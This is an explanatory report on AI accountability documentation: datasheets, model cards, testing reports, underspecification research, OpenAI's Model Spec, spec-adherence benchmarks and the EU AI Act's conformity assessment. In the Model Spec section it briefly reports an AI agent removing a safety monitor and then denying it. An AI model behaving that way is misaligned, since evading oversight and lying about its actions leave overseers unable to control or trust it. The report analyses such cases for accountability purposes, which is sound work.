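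Once the data exists, the team can describe it for other people in a datasheet, a format Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, which collects such proposals, suggests sections on a dataset's motivation, collection, processing, composition, use, distribution and maintenance. Data cards are a similar format, and *MetaGAI* (2026) lists their main subjects as provenance, collection, representativeness and ethical considerations. A good datasheet is largely a summary of the specification, the design document and the diary.

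### Testing

The testing report records which evaluations the team ran and the results. Hutchinson and colleagues emphasise two kinds of test. In requirements testing, the team checks the specification line by line, ideally recording a pass or a fail for each requirement. In adversarial testing, testers look for harm that no requirement covers, such as a privacy leak or an unexpected stereotype in the data. The template also has a table of untested requirements, with a reason for each. This table may be the most useful part of the template, since readers can easily mistake a missing result for a pass.

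The city assigns the testing to someone from its audit office who had no part in building the model. Of the 2,000 test claims, 1,900 are correct. The model wrongly flags 68 of these, or 3.6 per cent, which is within the limit. But it flags 19 of the 380 correct claims in other languages, or 5.0 per cent, compared with 49 of the 1,520 in the main language, or 3.2 per cent. The gap is 1.8 points, so the model fails. The smaller group has so few claims that four more or fewer wrong flags would change its rate by about one point, so the specification should also have fixed the sample size.

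The failed test is not itself a breach of duty, and the tester has done her work well. Someone does breach a duty if the city releases the model anyway, or if the report includes only the reassuring overall rate.

When a model passes, its developers can publish a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced while at Google. It covers the model's intended uses and limitations, the measures and decision thresholds, the test data, and results for separate groups and combinations of groups. Partnership on AI recommends separate results because a model with a much higher false positive rate for one group may be unfit for decisions about that group, and later users need to know. Publishing test details can also help people manipulate a system, so the city could reasonably publish its error rates and withhold the exact weight of each input.

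The model is only one part of what claimants encounter. A system card also describes the software and procedures around the model, and the team should write it at the end of testing, after joining the parts. AI companies also use the name "system card" for the long reports they publish with new models. Partnership on AI recommends recording how errors from different models interact, what happens to data before and after it reaches the model, what the system logs, and which ordinary product choices affect it. For the city, one such choice would be whether investigators see the score before they open a file. One person should be responsible for the whole card, because separate teams can contradict each other. For example, Partnership on AI describes one team writing that a system keeps no logs when another team's part of the system does keep them.

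### Maintenance

The maintenance plan has to exist before release. It covers correcting errors, adapting the system when conditions change, and preventing problems before they occur. Hutchinson and colleagues do not count a new requirement as maintenance, because it begins another round of analysis. They also think a team shouldn't create a dataset if it lacks the resources to maintain it and can't accept the risks of neglecting it. The plan needs a maintainer, a funder, and a way for people to report mistakes or contest the data.

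Partnership on AI adds items that teams easily forget: what triggers an update, who takes over if the maintainer leaves, whether anyone can still access the old version, and how long the model should stay in use. A team might, for example, update the model when a chosen measure reaches a certain level or after a year, whichever comes first.

The city can calculate its own trigger. Investigators will find out how many of the 1,000 flagged claims were correct, but not how many of the other 19,000 were. If 792 flags are wrong, the city has broken its limit even if every unflagged claim was correct, because 792 out of 19,792 correct claims is just over 4 per cent. With somewhat fewer wrongful flags, whether the city has broken its limit depends on how many unflagged claims were correct, so it has to check a random sample of them. The maintainer fails in her duty if she skips these checks or carries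 on as before after the count reaches 792.

### One requirement traced through six stages

The city labels its requirement R1 and uses the label in every document. The table shows R1 at each stage, from the reason for having a limit to the check after release.

| Stage | Document | Owner | Entry for R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Planning statement | Head of benefits | Wrongful investigations hurt claimants, so the city will use no model without a limit on them |
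| Analysis | Requirements specification | Policy officer | At most 4% of correct claims flagged; gap between language groups at most 1 point |
| Design | Design document | Lead data scientist | Test on 2,000 random claims; keep language out of the inputs but in the test data |
| Implementation | Implementation diary | Data engineer | Language recorded for all test claims; "papers missing" added as an input, with the reason |
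| Testing | Testing report | Tester from the audit office | Overall rate 3.6%: pass. Gap 1.8 points: fail. No release |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | Service manager | After release, count wrongful flags by language group; suspend the model at 792 in a year |

After the failed test, the team can trace the label back. Most of the 19 wrongly flagged claims in other languages had arrived with papers missing. The diary records who added missing papers as an input and why. The design document allowed any input that came from the claim itself, and the specification had no rule against this one. The team then retrains the model without the input and the gap shrinks, which is fairly good evidence that the input was the cause.

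The question remains why these claimants left out their papers. The city prints its forms only in the main language. The planning statement listed clearer forms as an alternative, but the head of benefits had rejected them as too expensive. An auditor who has the documents can take the question to the head of benefits, since neither the engineer nor the data scientist could have changed that decision.

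### How complete the documents are in practice

Most of the evidence concerns model cards and similar publications, because researchers can download them. Requirements specifications and implementation diaries usually stay inside companies. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves asked for more studies of what such documents cost and achieve. A company may publish a poor model card but keep excellent internal records, or the reverse.

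In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) made the first large count, covering all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 of these, or 43 per cent, had a model card, but they accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3 per cent of the cards, on limitations in 17.4 per cent and on evaluation in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39 per cent had a section on limitations and 47 per cent had one on evaluation. The evaluations tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which in the city's case would have hidden the gap between language groups.

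The same researchers added cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards in about 40 minutes each, which suggests that writing a card need not take long. Since someone who had not developed the models could write detailed cards, a detailed card is weak evidence that a model's developers kept records of their decisions.

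*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 large developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which others build. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses a particular piece of information. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies could then reply.

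The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Still, some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025.

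The scores for separate areas are more relevant to the stages:

| Area | Examples | Average score | Share of possible points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream | Data, computing power, training methods | 9.2 of 34 | 27% |
| Model | Capabilities, risks, evaluations, release | 13.8 of 30 | 46% |
| Downstream | Usage, policies, monitoring | 17.8 of 36 | 49% |

Upstream information is roughly what a design document and an implementation diary would contain, and companies disclose it the least. Midjourney and Mistral scored no points for it. Companies disclosed more about testing, but they often published results with too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the work. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, an overlap that can inflate scores.

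Smaller studies of Hugging Face also found that technical facts were more complete than warnings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found the architecture, evaluation measures and computing requirements in over 90 per cent of them. About 60 per cent covered unsuitable uses, and about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model works.

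An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licences and base model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a program that builds these lists from what developers have put on Hugging Face, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The required fields were always complete, but they cover little more than the file's structure and the model's identity. Fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental effects were often weak or missing. The program can miss information that developers published elsewhere, so the actual documentation is probably somewhat better.

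Nearly every popular open-weight model now has a card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found cards for 498, safety-specific content in 376 and an acceptable-use policy in 106. These figures don't show how much practice has improved since 2022, because Liang and colleagues counted models of every size and popularity. Within the 500, popularity had almost no relationship to how much a card contained. The developer's identity mattered far more, which suggests that what goes into a card depends on each developer's habits. A common standard might change that, and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a September 2025 draft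 standard that has templates for both datasets and models.

The figure for safety content also comes from a keyword search. Chae and colleagues found that many of the passages were general disclaimers, such as a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", and described no test method or observed failures. If the city had written only that its model may sometimes flag correct claims, no test could contradict its statement of limitations.

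## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

A specification is only useful if a system could fail it. For an ordinary program, engineers can usually write one, because they know which rule they want the program to follow. Many learned systems exist because nobody could write the rule, and that seems to leave nothing to check them against. Kroll comes close to this argument when he discusses rules that designers leave to the system. Spelled out, it runs:

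1. To verify a system's behaviour, somebody has to compare it with a specification.
2. Engineers choose machine learning because nobody can write down the rule they want.
3. A specification of the system's full behaviour would be that rule.
4. So the full behaviour has no specification, and nobody can verify it.

People can often recognise a right answer without being able to say how they got it, so a team can specify what a model should do without writing the rule itself. Nobody can write a rule that finds buses in photographs, but almost anyone can say whether a photograph has a bus in it. A team can therefore collect 10,000 labelled photographs and require the model to match the labels on 95 per cent of them. Engineers also sometimes use machine learning when they could write a rule. A bank could score applicants with a hand-written points system and still prefer a learned model because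 it makes fewer mistakes.

A learned system can have a specification, but the specification doesn't cover most of the system's behaviour. The requirement about buses, for example, applies only on average, and only to photographs like those in the collection. It doesn't specify what the model should do with a photograph taken in snow, or which mistakes matter most.

### Missing rules, stand-in measures and disputed aims

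With buses, people agree on the answers but can't state the rule, so more labelled examples help. Examples help less when somebody has to interpret a standard, such as whether a patient's consent was "informed" or whether copying a text was fair use. In 2020, Kroll considered pattern-finding methods particularly ill suited to such work. Language models have since become much better at interpreting text, but a fluent answer doesn't settle who has the authority to interpret the standard.

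Another problem arises when a team uses what it can measure as a substitute for what it wants. Kroll describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had a rule of sending these patients straight to intensive care, where closer attention kept more of them alive. The low rating correctly predicted the recorded deaths, but anyone deciding whom to admit needs to know who would be in danger without that care. Testing the model on more of the same records would only have supported the low rating, so it took people who knew about asthma to notice the mistake.

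The stand-in can also get worse with use. Under Goodhart's law, which Kroll cites, people change their behaviour to do well on a measure once it becomes a target. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to train pupils for the test.

People may also disagree about the aim. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people share a broad idea of it but disagree about how to put it into practice. He gives the example of COMPAS, a score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. The designers had required a given score to mean the same risk for everybody, and because arrest rates differed by race, the disparity followed mathematically from that requirement.

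Invented numbers show why. Suppose that 60 per cent of people rated high risk are later re-arrested, and 20 per cent of those rated low risk, in both of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, re-arrested | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Not re-arrested, in total | 500 | 700 |
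| Of these, wrongly rated high risk | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, but among people who would not be re-arrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. Unless the predictions were perfect, the designers could equalise these error rates only by letting a high score mean different things in the two groups. Test data can't settle which requirement to give up, so someone with the authority to choose must do so, and the specification should name that person.

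### Equal test scores, different models

A team may settle on an aim and measure it well, yet still not determine which model it will get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline (the data, architecture and training procedure) underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

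Let *R(f)* be the expected error of a model *f* on such data, and let *F\** be the set of models whose error is close to the lowest possible. A test that measures only *R(f)* can't distinguish between the models in *F\**. Which one the team gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data.

The paper's simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and this is all that can be estimated from the early data. The rate is 0.2 a day if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, so a forecaster who checked only the fit would have no reason to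 prefer either. But in the first version about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second under 5 per cent.

To look for the same effect in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in small choices such as the random seed. They confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on an ordinary test, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

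Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so they were practically interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread is the evidence of underspecification, since the lower average shows only that pixelated images are hard. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on 51 per cent of the images, compared with about 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A set of 30 larger models, trained on far more images, did better on average but also varied much more on these harder tests.

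The results for language matter more for accountability. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. They then measured how closely each model's guesses about "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in various occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Every one of these models would have met a specification that required 96 per cent accuracy. A team could also have picked one of the less stereotyped models with little or no loss of accuracy, so a forum could fairly ask why it hadn't.

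The medical evidence is weaker. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera that was missing from their training data. Ten models for skin conditions differed more within some skin types than overall, but the researchers could rule out chance with any confidence for only one type, and they called that analysis exploratory. The effect also appeared in 1,000 simple linear models that the researchers built to predict eye pressure from genes, so it isn't limited to neural networks. A linear model's performance on British test subjects did little to predict its performance on other people.

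D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the architecture or learning method behind it. A developer who retrains a model with the same code and data can't assume the old result still holds.

### Later work on seeds and gaps

Two models with the same score can also be right about different cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a language model that each score 60 per cent, though only 20 per cent of their predictions overlap. If a lender used such models, the outcome for many applicants would depend on the random seed, even though the reported accuracy stayed the same.

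Some evidence suggests that the random seed matters less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next word. The models first grew alike and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed less about rare words and words that carry content than about common ones like "the". These results are encouraging for large models, but models that agree on the next word of ordinary text may still differ under unusual conditions.

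Repeating the BERT experiment on a leading model would mean paying for its training many times over. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. Results from models this small are only a rough guide to commercial ones.

"Underspecified" also has a more everyday meaning: the instructions left something out. If a model gives consistent answers over repeated runs, that is poor evidence that its instructions were complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests this on models that write code from incomplete task descriptions. Their programs became less consistent on average, but for a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, a model kept to a single interpretation even over 25 attempts.

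### Specifying part of the behaviour

A team can specify a good deal about a model's behaviour even if it can't specify everything. D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for an explicit statement about a model's behaviour that a stress test could prove false. A contract can limit the difference in error rates between groups, as the city's rule about languages did in the benefits example. It can also require similar accuracy under new conditions, such as images from a different camera, or the same output when one detail of the input changes.

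Changing one detail works well for spelling mistakes but less well for race. Kroll warns that changing only a person's race rarely produces a case that can be analysed sensibly, because race is bound up with so much else in their life. The mortgage scenarios of Fung and colleagues have this weakness, and they also fail to detect models that use postcodes.

Some limits don't depend on the learned rule. According to Kroll, engineers of aircraft and medical devices begin with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must always move the corresponding part of the wing, the designers fit several motors in case one fails. Similarly, a hospital that uses a learned model to suggest drug doses can add a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above a fixed maximum. An engineer can check those lines without knowing how the model arrives at its suggestions.

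Partial specifications counter much of the original argument, since each added requirement rules out some of the models in *F\**. But somebody has to think of each requirement. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 language models a dozen or so stress tests of reasoning about pairs of sentences, and scores on different tests were mostly only weakly related. Passing the tests a team thought of is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass others. This problem is separate from how many cases each test needs.

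### Specifying the procedure

A team that can't specify the right output can often specify how people must produce it. In Kroll's example of a lottery, any ticket may win, so the winner's name doesn't show whether the draw was fair. An operator could run correct lottery software a million times and announce the result he liked best. The specification therefore has to cover the procedure, for example by requiring that every ticket is entered and that only one draw is held.

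For a learned system, the procedure might require a team to train the model with ten random seeds and report how much the results vary, to have a doctor review the factors in a medical model, or to have a named official choose between competing definitions of fairness. A forum can check whether the team took these steps even when it can't judge any of the model's outputs.

A team can follow a good procedure and still build a bad system. Kroll points to the many data breaches at organisations certified for following best practice. Proof that the team followed the procedure is evidence of care, which may matter a great deal when a court considers blame, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system will treat the next patient or applicant.

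### Oversight without a rule

Kroll also replies that accountability doesn't need a complete rule in advance. An overseer can look at what a system did and judge afterwards whether it was acceptable. Law already works this way, since legislatures often leave a statute vague on purpose because its supporters could never agree on the details, then rely on regulators and judges to work them out case by case. People who will never agree on a definition of fairness may still agree on who should hear complaints about it, and that body's decisions gradually amount to a policy.

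Such oversight only works if the records are accurate and the overseer can act on them. It also has two drawbacks that Kroll gives little attention to. The judgement, like any account given afterwards, can come too late for the people affected, and the developer can reasonably object that it is unfair to be punished under a standard nobody had announced. Oversight is therefore most convincing as an addition to partial specifications, for the cases they don't settle.

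Kroll's 2018 paper rejects another excuse developers may give, that nobody can understand a learned model. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and a forum can examine that person's reasons, if any, and how the team measured success without following the arithmetic inside the model. Cobbe and colleagues made the same argument about courts. Advertising companies often can't say why a certain person saw a certain advertisement, but they measure their systems closely enough to keep spending money on them. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to apply a learning method to data without considering what the result should capture. He compares this to medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but still have to meet a standard of care.

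Kroll goes too far when he calls inscrutability a choice in every case, since he accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism. A developer may honestly not know which shortcuts a training run has produced. But that is a reason to test for them, and since D'Amour and colleagues published their results, it has been hard to claim that nobody could have known similar models might behave differently. Kroll's standard is also clearest for a system with one purpose. It is less clear what fitness for purpose means for a chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like.

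### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, specifies learned behaviour in ordinary language. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company wants its models to use sound judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but to keep to what people intend and accept human oversight.

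This version centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what they mean. Honesty, for example, covers the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

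The Model Spec's provisions are not equally binding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that root-level rules come only from OpenAI, that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users or developers can change.

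A breach is easiest to establish when a rule is firm and the facts are on record. A week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If the logs record the removal, the denial was false, and no reading of the honesty provisions would excuse it. But when a model departs from a default, a forum has to look at the whole conversation before calling it a breach, because the user may have asked for the departure.

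Other provisions leave room for judgement, so a forum can identify only the extreme cases. The text that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility "when appropriate", but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. A model that mentions the risk and then helps with the email has complied. A model that helps without comment has arguably complied too, because the text doesn't settle when a comment is appropriate. A model that secretly softens the email because it predicts that the user will be grateful later has broken the provision.

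Worked examples could narrow this middle ground, as precedents do in law. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the Spec gives little guidance on the cases where a forum would need it most.

OpenAI both writes this specification and has to meet it. In the October revision, it moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. Kroll warns that review suffers when a product and its specification keep changing together, so a forum should judge a model against a version of the specification from a stated date. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A departure from the Spec therefore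 shows that the model missed its target, but the company has breached a duty only if it owed someone that behaviour.

### Measuring adherence to the Model Spec

*SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of whether models follow their own developers' published specifications. One language model writes prompts to test each statement in a specification, the model being tested answers them, and another model judges the answers. The researchers tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The score therefore depends partly on how the judging model interprets the specification, which is a serious limitation when the wording is open to interpretation.

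*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) deals with open wording more directly. Its judge receives the entire Model Spec and can rate a response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, using the last only where the Spec is unclear. Without that option, the judge would have to count gaps in the Spec as successes or failures of the model.

*BMMS* (2026) tests models under pressure against the rules marked as hard constraints in the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-4o violated 41.5 per cent of these rules and its newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 per cent. Two Claude models, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, violated 22.0 and 23.2 per cent. GPT-4o is sixteen months older than that version of the Spec, which could explain its higher rate, but GPT-5.5 came out after the Spec and closed only about half of the gap between GPT-4o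 and the Claude models.

Anthropic didn't write the Model Spec, so its models' better results probably reflect a general caution that happens to satisfy many of OpenAI's rules. The percentages measure behaviour under pressure, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see a violation. They may still apply in part to the October 2026 version, since Mowshowitz found its red lines unchanged. But they cover only the firmest rules, and a model could follow all of them and still handle the angry email badly.

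## Legal duties to document each stage, and who checks them

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec voluntarily and can revise it at any time. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act will require companies that make high-risk systems to document how they build and test each one. Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The bank's lending model falls under Annex III, and the city's model for ranking benefit claims probably does too.

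Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system. A city that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### Duties at each stage

Most of the Act's duties match one of the six life-cycle stages, though the Act isn't organized around them. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and *Annex IV* lists what it must contain.

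| Stage | Provision | What the provider must do or record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Annex IV | State the system's intended purpose |
| Analysis | Article 9 | Identify risks, reduce them, and judge whether those that remain are acceptable |
| Design | Annex IV | Record the key design choices, with the reasons, assumptions and trade-offs behind them |
| Implementation | Article 10, Annex IV | Use data that meets quality criteria, and record its origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
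| Testing | Annex IV | Keep test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed |
| Maintenance | Article 12, Annex IV | Build in automatic logging, describe later changes, and plan how to monitor the system after release |

Article 9 requires risk management through the whole life of the system, although the work starts at the analysis stage. Article 17 also covers every stage. It requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the provider works. The European Commission's text of *Article 17* lists 13 things these procedures must cover, and the last is an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This is close to having a named owner for each stage, although the Act doesn't require a signature at every stage. If a bank complies with the governance rules in EU financial law, the Act treats most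 of Article 17 as fulfilled, so a regulator would have to look for the owners in the bank's ordinary governance records.

Of the five documents that Hutchinson and colleagues proposed for datasets, Annex IV covers the design document and the testing report well, but it is weaker on the first and last stages of the work. A provider must state what a system is for, but not why it built the system or what alternatives it considered. The city's file would have to include the 5.0 per cent error rate for claims in other languages, but it could omit that the head of benefits rejected clearer forms. Annex IV also doesn't require anything like the data engineer's implementation diary.

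The Act sets no limits on error rates either. The provider has to report accuracy for the groups on whom the system will be used and explain why the measures it chose are appropriate. If the city had allowed wrongful flags on 8 per cent of correct claims instead of 4, it would have had to justify that figure, but no article requires a lower one. Much of the assessment therefore compares a system with a specification that its provider wrote.

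### What applies in December 2026

No provider has to meet these high-risk duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Their main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

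The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates after this change:

| Start | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time some older systems had to start marking synthetic content |
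| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

Enforcement is still uneven. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that enforcement can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale.

One documentation duty already in force requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on them. The list of required contents in *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, begins with the tasks the model is meant to perform. For the bank whose chatbot runs on another company's language model, this means that the developer now owes a public authority an account of the model, even if the bank never sees it.

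The start dates also exempt some older systems. If a provider puts a system on the market before its start date, the high-risk duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A bank that introduces a lending model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to write the Annex IV file. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the city could not avoid the duties this way.

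### Who assesses which systems

Before release, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. Under Annex VI the provider does this itself. Under Annex VII it applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The European Commission's text of *Article 43*, read with the July 2026 amendments, assigns systems as follows:

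| System | Assessor |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, benefits and policing | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

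When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system assessed under Annex VII, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A product manufacturer may forgo an outside assessor only if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

The bank and the city would therefore both assess themselves. *Annex VI* requires them to verify that the quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the technical documentation for compliance with the Act, and verify that the development process and the monitoring plan are consistent with that documentation. None of these tasks requires a new test. The third is a process check, but the people who do it work for the organisation that developed the system.

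In Bovens's terms, there is no outside forum at this point. National authorities may become one later, since the technical documentation must contain enough for them to judge whether the system complies. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it has stronger powers. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, bring in independent experts and impose fines, including for misleading answers. An organisation that expects such an inspection has a reason to assess itself honestly, though a weak one if inspections are rare.

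A practical argument for self-assessment is that there may not be enough qualified assessors. The Commission can extend outside assessment under Annex VII to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Making outside assessment compulsory while there are few such bodies would mostly cause delays.

### What a notified body sees

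Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, a notified body starts with the Annex IV file and the provider's written procedures, and can then get further access in steps.

Where relevant, the assessor gets full access to whatever training, validation and test data its task requires. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity, and it must give reasons for the request. The provider must also let the assessor into the premises where development takes place, and the assessor returns for periodic audits.

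These powers allow all three checks. The assessor can test behaviour, the certificate has to contain the data needed to identify the system, and site visits can show whether staff follow the procedures. But the assessor has to run its own tests only if the provider's results don't satisfy it, so a provider could get its certificate without anyone outside the company running the model.

The assessor also relies on the provider to say what happened during development. Suppose a company trained fifty versions of a face-matching model, tested them all on the same photographs and logged only the three best. Its signed reports could be accurate about those three and still mislead, because the highest of fifty scores overstates how well that model performs. An assessor might discover this by testing the model on new photographs, but would see no reason in the file to do so.

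If a notified body refuses an application because the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, which can be expensive. The provider chooses the notified body but must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it can't apply to several at once and choose the most lenient decision.

### Documents and behaviour in a list of 66 checks

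The articles of the Act are too general for an assessor to check directly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates them into specific checks. It groups the Act's duties under 11 requirements. Seven of these, including human oversight, transparency and fairness, come from the European Commission's earlier ethics guidelines. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper then divides the 11 into 48 smaller requirements with 66 checks, drawing on international standards, an auditors' manual and the research literature.

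Each check is either a control, which concerns procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It has at least one of four targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. Buscemi and colleagues chose these broad targets over detailed life-cycle stages so that lawyers and engineers could both use the list. This makes it harder to trace a failure to its stage, because a bad decision in planning and a careless entry in a test log both count as "processes".

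Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Five of the tests concern technical robustness, and none concern human oversight, accountability, quality management or record-keeping. Processes are a target of 45 checks, and the model is a target of nine.

The true share of checks that examine behaviour is hard to determine because the labels err in both directions. Some controls are best checked on the running system, such as whether a person can take over at any time, while an assessor could complete seven of the 13 tests by reading reports. For the red-teaming check, the assessor only has to examine whether testers have attacked the system to find its weaknesses. The fairness check requires that somebody applied fairness measures to protected groups but sets no limit on the gap, so a report with a gap of 1.8 points would satisfy it in the city's case.

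Roughly four-fifths of the list concerns how an organisation works and what it has written down, and less than a fifth requires anyone to look at the model's outputs. The list isn't official, and Buscemi and colleagues don't present it as complete. But it follows the Act closely, and the Act mostly requires procedures and records.

The list was tried out on a system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker. The system monitors the network that connects a vehicle's electronic parts and uses machine learning to detect traffic that looks like a cyberattack. Engineers can override its decisions, and it alerts a person when its confidence is low. The team tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with artificial data, including manipulated timing messages. The documentation is supposed to list known limitations, such as poor coverage of rare timing attacks.

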